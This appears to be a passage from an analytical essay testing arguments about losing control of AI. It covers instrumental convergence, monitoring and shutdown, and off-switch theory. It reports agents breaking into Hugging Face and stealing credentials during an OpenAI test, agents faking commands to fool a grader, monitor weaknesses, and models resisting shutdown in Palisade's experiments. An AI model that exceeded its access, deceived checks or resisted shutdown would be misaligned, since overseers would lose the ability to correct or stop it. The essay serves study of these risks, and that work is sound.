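4. Nothing in its goal counts against hurting people, so it will hurt them whenever this leads to more wins.

Omohundro applied this reasoning to many kinds of systems besides chess robots, and Bostrom built on his work. Whether an agent is meant to cure diseases or make paperclips, it will usually do better if it survives, keeps its present goals, becomes more intelligent, and has better technology and more resources. Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents would pursue these things, an idea known as instrumental convergence.

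Omohundro (2016) writes in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that the basic logic is simple enough for his nine-year-old nephew to explain to friends. The post allows for exceptions, such as an agent whose goal is to turn itself off. Omohundro also saw no evidence that giving AI suitable goals would be extremely hard, though simple proposals tend to reintroduce the same problems in a more complicated form.

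Critics mostly accept that power and survival are useful, but deny that an agent will therefore pursue them. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but isn't trying to get it, because it would take too much effort. An AI whose only goal is to bring someone milk as soon as possible would fail if it stopped to hoard resources. Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Svarc argued that a catastrophe also requires far more than some interest in power, and very few people who want a higher salary also want to rule the world.

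Omohundro and Thorstad disagree less than they seem to. Omohundro's robot becomes a killer only because its goal includes nothing but chess, and he proposes building in cooperative goals. Thorstad expects that a model trained on a vast range of human writing will already understand what matters to people well enough. They mainly disagree about how reliably training gives an AI the scruples that the chess robot lacks, and thought experiments can't settle that.

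### Counting the possible goals

Some researchers have tried to prove that most goals favour staying switched on. A simplified version of the best-known proof, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, works by counting. Suppose an agent can end up in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown, and can reach the other nine only by staying on. If its goal assigns values to the states at random, each state is equally likely to have the highest value, so shutdown is the best option for only one goal in ten. With 1,000 states, it is the best option for one goal in 1,000.

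Thorstad answers with an imaginary place called Dreamland. Designers replace the single shutdown state with many harmless ones, where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If there are 90 such states and nine others, the best state is in Dreamland for 90 goals out of 99, or 91%. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would choose to count sheep forever. Either this is an easy way to make AI safe, or a sensible agent would treat all 90 states as much the same, in which case counting states doesn't predict much about shutdown either.

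The larger problem is that developers don't pick goals at random. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Three of these four options are terrible, but nobody concludes that a typical passer-by has a 75% chance of choosing one of them. Upbringing makes some values much more likely than others, and so does training. The agent with the bucket shows that training can produce a goal the developers didn't intend, but this is still very different from picking a goal at random.

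Even for random goals, the case for instrumental convergence is weaker than Bostrom suggested. Gallow finds only three tendencies: agents favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires, or give them more choices later. He finds no general tendency to seek survival or resources. The tendency to preserve present desires is still worrying, because an agent with the wrong goals would have some reason to resist correction.

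Tarsney defends a limited version of the argument. Power is useful for most goals, but it is often impossible to say which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. If one option brings money and another expertise, for example, the argument doesn't predict which the agent will choose. It is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because an agent that could bring about any outcome could bring about its favourite, whatever that was. The argument is therefore least informative about present systems and most informative about the extremely powerful ones that catastrophe arguments are about.

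### Whether AI models pursue goals for long enough

Seizing power takes time and pays off late, so the argument mainly concerns agents that plan a long way ahead and can act on the wider world, and a chess program does neither. Responsible Intelligent Systems points out that a chess program searches only through chess positions, so it could not discover the option of bribing its opponent, however much computing power it had. The blog post concedes that a program able to act outside the game would be different. It would be unsurprising, for example, if a military drone that could identify and kill people was taught chess and then killed its opponent.

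That concession matters much more now than it did in 2018. Companies give AI agents web browsers, email accounts and the ability to write and run programs. This makes the agents useful, but it also means nobody can list in advance everything they might do. OpenAI's agent, for example, could find a route to Hugging Face that nobody had meant to create.

Whether trained models pursue goals consistently over long tasks is a separate question. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, note that a language model is not an optimiser until reinforcement learning makes it act like one. They measured how much of models' error is systematic, using the formula

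error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the correct setting for a thermostat is 20 degrees. One agent always sets it to 23, and another sets it to 17 half the time and 23 the other half. The average squared error is 9 for both. The first agent's error is all bias, because it makes the same mistake every time, while the second's is all variance, because its settings vary but average 20. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second. A model that competently pursued the wrong goal would resemble the first.

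The researchers gave models exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, mostly running each at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more their mistakes resembled the second agent's. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

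This is the best experimental support for the rebuttal, but it has limits. The leading models in the study, such as Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, date from 2025. The tests also count any consistent departure from a known right answer as bias, and a model that always gives the same wrong answer in a biology exam isn't pursuing a wrong goal. Combining several attempts made the errors more consistent, and companies could easily do this in their products. OpenAI's agent, which used newer models, kept to one objective through thousands of actions. A single incident can't overturn a trend, but researchers could repeat the measurements with current models on tasks that take days. If most failures were still scattered, that would support the rebuttal, whereas agents repeatedly taking the same forbidden shortcut would count against it.

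Companies have a strong incentive to make agents more consistent, because customers will pay more for an agent that can finish a month-long project. An agent that loses track of its goal is safer in one respect but a worse product.

### Physical harm without a body

The fourth claim is the easiest to refute in principle. Generals and heads of state do nearly all of their physical harm by sending messages, and software can send messages too. An AI could get help from people who don't want a catastrophe. With access to money, it could hire them online for small jobs whose purpose they didn't know, as fraudsters already do when they recruit couriers through fake job advertisements. It could also persuade or blackmail people, or impersonate their employers.

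Software can also damage machinery directly. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium plant while giving the technicians false readings. It shows that an AI wouldn't need a body to do such damage, but not that an AI could do it by itself, because people wrote and released Stuxnet. The 2023 essay *Stuxnet, not Skynet* argues that an AI could defeat humanity with drones, cyberweapons, biological weapons and robots, without exotic inventions such as nanotechnology. But its scenario begins with a vastly superhuman AI that secretly takes over the leading AI companies, so a reader who doubts that step has no reason to accept the rest.

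Robots would give AI a more direct way to act, and they are improving quickly. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind model for controlling robots. In a demonstration on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot took metal brackets from bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, with 96% success. DeepMind didn't disclose how many attempts this covers or how fast the robot worked, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report. At 96% success, a robot that handled 1,000 parts a day would leave about 40 mistakes for someone to fix.

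General-purpose language models can now also control robots. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models steered a simulated humanoid through ten household and industrial tasks. They practised each task five times, kept only their own notes and code from practice, and then tried it in ten new scenes. Simulation is a more forgiving test than a production line because mistakes don't break anything.

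Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks two general-purpose language models above every system designed specifically to control robots. It also reports that the relative ability of the best system rose more than ninefold in three months, compared with 2.4-fold in the previous year. The ninefold rise is less dramatic than it sounds because Playground, which sells robot evaluations, measures ability by the odds of outperforming an older system. A rise to odds of 104 to 1 means winning about 99% of comparisons instead of 92%. A more informative figure is the share of benchmark tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time, which rose from 25% to 43%. Robots remain slow, and most tasks in tests with real robots are still unsolved.

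People have also made wrong predictions about robots for decades. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite an analyst who thought in 1983 that a real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. These failures are a good reason to distrust confident dates. They are weaker evidence about systems that learn new tasks from a few attempts, because such systems didn't exist when those predictions were made.

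### What AI still needs people for

AI can do physical harm without a body, but it can't yet keep itself running without people. Its chips eventually fail, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, and both rely on engineers and many specialised suppliers. Data centres also need electricity and cooling, so people have to maintain power stations, extract and deliver fuel, and repair power lines after storms. Being able to do a simple task such as sorting brackets doesn't equip a robot to do most of this work.

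For now, this dependence on people favours the rebuttal. According to *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, the hard part of killing humanity would be automating the economy first, because an AI that killed everyone too early would be left with an economy that no longer worked. The argument for instrumental goals also implies that an AI that planned years ahead would have a reason to keep people alive and working for as long as it needed them.

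That protection depends on the AI planning ahead, so it doesn't cover every kind of catastrophe. A person who used AI to start a pandemic might not care whether the data centres kept running, and a malfunctioning system might not take its need for them into account. An AI could also need people's work without leaving them in charge, just as colonial rulers depended on the labour of the people they ruled, often for generations. Workers could use their position to stop an AI only if enough of them recognised the danger and refused to work.

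Readers of the essay disagreed about how long the dependence would last. One pointed out that an AI would have to automate only the industries it used, such as mining, transport and computer manufacturing, and could ignore food and medicine. Another thought the scenario supported a different policy from the essay's. If an AI needs robot factories, armed drones or virus laboratories to kill people, governments could strictly control those instead of limiting how intelligent AI may become. This would help against any AI that couldn't persuade the people in control to give it access, provided someone could identify the dangerous equipment in advance.

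AI's dependence on people to maintain its physical infrastructure is easier to observe than its goals. Solar farms can already run for long periods with few visits, so chip factories and power grids are better tests. If robots could keep both running for a year with nobody on site, including repairs and spare parts, this part of the rebuttal would be much weaker. If robots in 2030 still needed a person to step in several times a day, it would remain a strong reason to doubt that AI could do without humanity any time soon.

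## "Someone can pull the plug": whether people would notice and act in time

As long as an AI depends on people to run its power stations, people can cut its power. Leading models run on chips in data centres, and the companies that own or rent those chips can switch them off, disconnect them from the internet, or cancel the passwords and keys that let an AI agent use other computers. They can do this without understanding the model's goals.

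President Trump gave a cheerful version of the rebuttal in September 2026, while Anthropic researchers were warning that AI could destroy humanity. "We'll have a little gear. Boom. 'I really don't like that robot,'" he said, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The remark denies premise 4 of the loss-of-control argument, that people fail to stop a dangerous system. It relies on five premises of its own:

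1. A switch exists that would stop the system.
2. Someone notices that the system needs stopping.
3. Someone with the authority to use the switch decides to do so in time.
4. The system does not prevent it.
5. No copy of the system runs elsewhere.

This rebuttal assumes that a switch exists and that someone will notice the problem and decide to act in time. These assumptions depend on people and organisations, and they can fail even with software that has no goals, doesn't resist and runs in only one place.

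### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital began using new software to send orders to stock exchanges. A technician had forgotten to copy it to one of eight servers. On that server, an old, unused function became active again and kept trading after it had filled customers' orders. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million.

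Everyone at Knight wanted the trading to stop, and Knight controlled the servers. In the hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and people didn't usually read them. Once trading began, the technology team had to look for the fault in a live market, without proper procedures for such an emergency. They tried to fix it by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working, among other attempts, but this set off the old function on those servers too.

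Few failures cost $10 million a minute, and an AI would probably need much longer than 45 minutes to become unstoppable, so people would have more time than Knight had. But Knight's staff had an easier problem in one respect, because they could see the losses mounting and knew something was wrong.

### What there is to switch off

A leading AI model runs on many computers at once, so there is no single plug. Axios describes companies building several ways to stop or restrain AI systems instead. MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop one request, one agent or, in an emergency, everything running under a customer's account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs to do its work. MuleSoft says the switch works even if the agent tries to evade it, though this is the company's claim about its own product.

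Switching off a single agent causes little disruption, but the operator has to know which agent is misbehaving. An operator who doesn't know must shut down a whole service or data centre and stop all the harmless work it is doing. The disruption therefore depends partly on how well people understand the problem when they have to act.

### OpenAI's summer of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's hacking test is the best-documented case of people having to notice and stop misbehaving agents. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

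| Date | What people knew and did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff on call trace it to the hacking test and advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | An internal service has crashed under the agents' activity. OpenAI finds that they had taken control of it, takes it offline and cancels their credentials. |
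| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has removed an AI intruder, without knowing whose it was. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruder has affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security tool raises another alert at 12:03 UTC. Staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37. |
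| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in, blocks the test completely and cuts its research sandboxes off from outside networks. |
| 23 July | Staff report that every job using this family of research models has stopped. |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds another version of the model and shuts it down. |

Supporters of the rebuttal can point out that cutting access worked. Hugging Face closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It could do this without knowing which model was responsible or controlling it, so an AI's owner isn't the only one who can cut off its access. OpenAI then stopped the tests on its own computers, and has reported no case of an agent continuing after staff ended its run.

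But OpenAI began shutting the tests down for good only 22 days after the alert of 27 June, and more than 11 days after agents regained internet access on 8 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI realised that its test was connected to the break-in only when it contacted Hugging Face about credentials it had found in its own investigation. Even on 19 July, five and a half hours passed between that day's alert and the first shutdowns, and in that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

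The decision of 27 June looks worse in hindsight than it probably did that day. The test was meant to show how well the models could hack, so an alert about hacking may have seemed normal. Stopping one run also might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI did intervene on 5 July, but the agents were back on the internet three days later because the tests restarted before the people in charge understood what had happened. The late-May sightings might have helped them understand it, but OpenAI says the leaders handling the July response did not see the significance of those sightings.

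The last two rows of the table show that people can fail to shut down a system because they have forgotten it is running. OpenAI wanted to stop every version of the model, and the whole company was focused on the problem, but it took another six days to find one it had missed.

### Whether the models left OpenAI's hardware

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online. The models themselves appear to have kept running at OpenAI, where their weights stayed, and to have sent commands to the outside machines, much as someone at home can operate a computer in an office. OpenAI reported that the agents took data, program code and credentials from others, but did not report that any copy of a model had left its own hardware.

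This doesn't prove that no copy escaped. The blog post *…but have the weights left the server?* calls an escaped copy unlikely but reasonably asks OpenAI to show independent experts that none exists. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says that OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour, but only from 7 to 13 July. The agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters on 19 July, after that period. Outsiders can't confirm that the models never ran elsewhere, though the published evidence makes it likely and a copy would have needed suitable hardware.

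### Whether anyone would notice

Anthropic learned of one of its incidents by luck. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts that an internal version of the company's Mythos model emailed a researcher who was having lunch in a park, although the model should not have had the access needed to send the email. An OpenAI employee told Booth that OpenAI carefully monitors agents on its coding platform, but that models under evaluation ran on a separate system with no monitoring by default. OpenAI therefore monitored its more routine work more closely than its tests of dangerous abilities.

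Human staff couldn't have followed the July agents unaided. METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Companies therefore use AI to monitor AI, often by having one model read the reasoning that another writes down as it works. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved these monitors using what it learned from the incident, so this result is weak evidence that they would catch something unfamiliar.

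Anthropic's tests of its own monitoring are more informative because they used attacks designed to get past it. Axios reports that the monitors examined each of 40 simulated attacks ten times. They caught eight of the attacks every time, 20 never, and the other 12 between one and nine times each, so a single examination would catch between 23% and 47% of the attacks. These figures come from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and Anthropic may have improved its monitoring since. METR also spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

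Monitoring could get harder if agents learn to falsify the records that people rely on. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained fake commands, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The agents were trying to fool the program that marked their test, not human investigators, and the fakes were fairly obvious. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its monitors use, whereas Cotra says the fakes did affect transcripts the investigators read. Both can be true if OpenAI and Cotra are describing different records. Cotra doubts that the next serious incident will be as easy to recognise.

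A missing alert weakens the rebuttal more than a slow response does. Better procedures can speed up a company's response, but only if an alert arrives.

### What it costs to stop

False alarms are the most ordinary reason people leave an off switch unused. Suppose a company's agents do a million jobs a day, ten of which are dangerous. A monitor that catches nine of the ten, and wrongly flags one harmless job in a thousand, will raise about 1,009 alarms a day, of which only nine, or 0.9%, will be real. Staff who investigate these alarms will learn that nearly all of them are false.

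Pausing every flagged job could still be right. In this example, it makes sense if a dangerous job would do more than 112 times as much harm as a pause (1,009 divided by 9). That threshold is easy to meet for an internal experiment, where a pause uses some staff time and leaves expensive chips idle. It is much harder to meet when the flagged system is running a hospital's appointments or a bank's payments.

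OpenAI has since changed its rules. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, a test like the one on 27 June, which continued because nobody saw a need to stop it, should stop unless somebody shows that it is safe. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. Automatic shutdown avoids the wait for a human decision, but every false alarm then interrupts work, so companies will be tempted to make the monitors less sensitive.

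Switching off AI becomes more disruptive as more organisations depend on it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, which led airlines to cancel thousands of flights and hospitals to postpone operations. Anyone thinking of switching off a widely used AI service would have to expect similar disruption. An official who did so and prevented a disaster might never be able to prove it, while the disruption would be widely reported.

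People may also need AI to deal with AI. Hugging Face used language models to detect its intruder and to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, which took hours instead of days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code, so it switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. A defender who had shut down all AI at the first sign of trouble would have lost the fastest way to find out what was happening.

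Competition also discourages companies from stopping, since a company that stops alone may lose customers and researchers to competitors that carry on. This was part of Jacob Coxon's complaint when he resigned. Competition should matter less for an emergency stop of a few hours than for a pause of several months, because few customers would switch suppliers that quickly. But it may not be clear at the outset how long a stop will last.

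### Companies that did stop

AI companies have accepted some of these drawbacks. The day before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, it revealed that it had shut down another internal model that had left its test environment. After the break-in, it took the research model out of use and imposed stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity" (OpenAI, 2026). It also paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. At the end of August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that it had delayed the release of its Astra model.

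OpenAI had little choice but to act, because by then the incident was public and state attorneys general were asking for documents. Anthropic's decision in November is better evidence of willingness to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

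Critics can reply that six weeks is not long. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. But their estimate measures how much the delay slows AI down, not whether a company will give up time and money for safety. Anthropic gave up both in a year when its competitors were releasing new models every few months.

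A planned delay is still much easier than an emergency stop. Amodei could choose the date and prepare for it, and smaller experiments continued. None of these decisions by OpenAI or Anthropic took a widely used product away from the people relying on it. They are strong evidence against the claim that competition makes stopping impossible, but weaker evidence about what a company would do if the dangerous model were its main source of income.

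### Laws about stopping and reporting

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and operating critical infrastructure. The requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it by up to 16 months.

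Article 14 mainly guarantees that a switch exists. It also requires that overseers be able to understand the system and spot problems, but it sets no time limit for noticing a problem or using the switch. Requiring a *safe* halt is sensible, since cutting the power to an AI that controls a chemical plant could cause an accident. However, the Act largely exempts research and testing done before a system reaches the market, so Article 14 would not have covered OpenAI's research model, which was never meant for sale.

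Reporting laws could help other companies and governments notice a danger early, but the American ones have high thresholds. Booth writes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to disclose an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The law did not compel OpenAI to disclose the July break-in. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, says the version the legislature first passed would have required disclosure, and blames lobbying by OpenAI and others for the change.

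European rules may have a similar gap. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that this duty may not cover the research model that did most of the work in the breach. Companies usually test their strongest models internally before anyone else can use them, so laws that apply only from a product's release don't cover the period when outsiders know least about it.

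A lower threshold would also have drawbacks. If companies had to report every agent that used the internet without permission, regulators would be flooded with trivial alarms, just as the companies' own staff are. A more practical rule might require a report whenever an AI system enters another organisation's computers without permission, however little damage it does.

### Timed shutdown drills

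AI companies could measure their response times with something like a fire drill. An outside group would start a harmless agent that imitates a dangerous one, without warning the staff, and record how long the staff take to notice it, how long they then take to decide what to do, and how long it is before the last copy stops. In OpenAI's July incident, these times were about eleven and a half days, five and a half hours, and almost ten days, if the first is counted from 8 July.

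Some drills should be held at night or at weekends, since the OpenAI alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on a Saturday or Sunday. Each drill should also imitate a kind of misbehaviour that the monitors' designers haven't seen. The company should publish its false alarms along with its times, because a monitor could catch every case simply by flagging everything.

If the leading companies regularly stopped such agents within an hour, and could list every running copy of their models, the rebuttal's claims about noticing and deciding would have good support. If these tasks took days, that would be strong evidence against those claims. A harder drill would switch off a popular AI service for an hour, with notice, to find out which hospitals, banks and government offices could manage without it. If hardly any could, that would be good reason to doubt that anyone would shut down such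 a service on suspicion alone.

Drills can't show what would happen with a system that tried to avoid shutdown, so real incidents will remain important evidence. Cotra expects that by about the end of February 2027 the leading agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and keep it running. If a company found and removed one within hours, that would be the best evidence yet for the rebuttal, while a discovery by outsiders months after the event would be strong evidence against it. A lack of reports will be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that there are no hidden agents or that companies have failed to notice them.

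## Whether an AI would resist being switched off

Knight Capital's trading software did nothing to keep itself running, and OpenAI has reported no agent that carried on after staff ended its run in July 2026. The rebuttal "someone can pull the plug" assumes that much more capable systems will be just as passive. Its defenders often say that a machine has no survival instinct unless someone programs one into it. The usual reply is that a machine with a task doesn't need the instinct to resist being switched off, because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Theorists have worked out some conditions under which that reply holds, and researchers have recently tested it on real models.

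### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed a simple game between a person and a robot. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U. Its designers built it to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure whether the action would help or harm, so U could be positive or negative. The robot has three options:

- It can act without asking. This is worth E[U], the average of the possible values of U, weighted by their probabilities.
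- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. A person who judges perfectly allows the action only when U is positive, so this is worth E[max(U, 0)], the same average with 0 in place of every negative value.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Deferring to the person has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person prevents the bad outcome. The robot therefore does not disable the switch.

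Now suppose U is +10 with a probability of 0.9 and −5 with a probability of 0.1. Acting is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9, so the robot still defers, but it gains only half a point. If the person errs one time in five, they block a fifth of the good actions and allow a fifth of the bad ones. Deferring is then worth 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 7.1, and the robot does better by acting, even if it has to disable the switch first.

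| Possible values of U | Act | Switch itself off | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to someone who errs one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 (60%) or −20 (40%) | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| +10 (90%) or −5 (10%) | 8.5 | 0 | 9 | 7.1 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a person who judges perfectly is never worse for the robot than its other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. This is because the person's decision gives the robot information about how good the action is. If the robot believed that being switched off had nothing to do with whether the action was good, it would have no reason to keep the switch working.

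In the first example, the robot would defer to anyone who errs less than about 43% of the time, but in the second only to someone who errs less than about 5%. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of human error. A machine should sometimes ignore the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

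Whether a machine would let people stop it depends on how unsure it is about what they want and how much it trusts their judgement. Progress in AI could reduce both, because a system that understood people better would have less to learn from their objections and would notice more of their mistakes.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that an AI that knows things a person doesn't may avoid shutdown, even if it shares the person's goals and the person is fully rational. For example, someone who knows only that an alarm has gone off may sensibly stop a machine that can see that the alarm is faulty.

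All of these results assume that the machine is trying to do what is best for the person, which a misaligned machine is not doing. If a machine's only aim is a high test score, a person's wish to stop it shows that the person is unhappy but not that the score will be low, so the machine has no reason to defer.

### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) asks whether developers could build an AI that lets people switch it off even if they failed to give it the right goals. The AI would have to shut down when someone presses a button, not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. Three theorems in the paper suggest that these requirements conflict.

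The first theorem covers agents that plan at least one step ahead, have consistent preferences and don't object to tampering with the shutdown button in itself. Such an agent will try to stop the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome in which it keeps running, and will try to get it pressed if it prefers the outcome in which it shuts down. Only an agent with no preference between the two outcomes can be relied on to leave the button alone.

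Such neutrality is rare in useful agents, according to the second theorem. Take an agent whose job is to discover facts. It may find zero to five facts before it is shut down, whether that happens early or late, and for a given shutdown time it prefers more facts to fewer. Pairing each early outcome with each late one gives 6 × 6 = 36 pairs. If the agent can rank every pair of outcomes, it can be neutral about at most six of these, because an early outcome that is as good as finding three facts late can't also be as good as finding four late. It has a preference about shutdown in the other 30 or more.

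The problem is worse if the agent is patient. Suppose it would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and regards a day without discoveries as no better than a day switched off. Thornley's third theorem implies that it would give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown tonight. An agent that never gave up results now for more later would be no good at long projects, so developers have a reason to build agents that will sacrifice results to stay on.

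In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects to the condition that the agent doesn't mind tampering. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when told to, because the request changes what the dog prefers. An urgent request to shut down should likewise change the preferences of an AI that cares about people's wishes, and it is also evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. The dog sometimes disobeys, but Thorstad doesn't fear being eaten by it. Thorstad similarly accepts that AI will not always do what people want, but thinks this is far from ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

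Thornley considered training agents to dislike tampering, but doubts that anyone could tell whether the training had worked. An agent might learn not to block the button but still talk people out of pressing it. Its dislike might also be too weak to stop it from taking an unusually tempting opportunity to tamper. Thorstad is right that the theorems don't show catastrophe is likely, since they don't show that real agents will meet their conditions. But a developer who intends to rely on the off switch needs evidence that it will work, and this gap in the theorems doesn't provide it.

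In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes agents that have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. When the lengths differ, the agent chooses at random, however good or bad the outcomes are. It therefore won't give up anything to run for longer, even if its other goals are badly wrong. Experiments with simple agents that collect coins on a grid have gone well. Thorstad objects that choosing at random makes the agents perform worse. If an agent could collect many more coins by running for three more steps, an ordinary agent would take the extra steps, while Thornley's would do so only some of the time. The loss grows with the number of coins. Companies that want agents for month-long projects might not accept such a loss unless they had to.

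### Palisade's experiments

In September 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research published experiments on whether existing models resist shutdown. It ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026). Each model had to solve a series of maths problems on a computer. Partway through, the model received a message that the computer would shut down when the model requested the next problem. Palisade counted a trial as resistance if the model prevented the shutdown and went on to further problems.

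Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when they had not been told to allow it. This is not very surprising, since they had a task and no instruction to put anything before it. The effect of an explicit instruction is more informative. When the user's message told the models to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when the message added that it should allow shutdown even with the task unfinished, and to 2% when it was told that this took priority over "literally any other instruction".

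But Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter wording raised Grok 4's resistance from 93% to 97%. The difference probably comes from where Palisade put the instruction. It can go in the user's message or in the system prompt, which holds a company's standing instructions to the model. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* notes that Palisade saw more resistance when the instruction was in the system prompt. That is odd, because developers generally train models to give the system prompt more weight. It is also inconvenient for a company that wants to state its shutdown rule once for all users.

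Palisade ran a similar experiment with a robot dog in February 2026. A language model steered the dog around a room with a large shutdown button. After seeing a person press the button, the model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation, according to Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced the resistance in simulation but didn't end it. Ten trials are far too few to estimate a rate for the real robot, but they show that the behaviour isn't confined to maths problems.

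### Were the instructions ambiguous?

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offer a simpler explanation than a will to survive. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, they argue that the models in Palisade's tests received conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and that it was unclear which took priority. They tested this explanation on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar setting, with 1,000 runs for each version of the instructions.

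| What the model was told | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| To allow a shutdown if a warning came | 84% |
| That allowing shutdown came before everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the problems | 100% |

The 7% looks worse than it is, because the researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even a quick look around before complying. The clarified instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. The row about replacement is the most informative, since a model that valued its own survival should have resisted most when told that its developers would wipe it.

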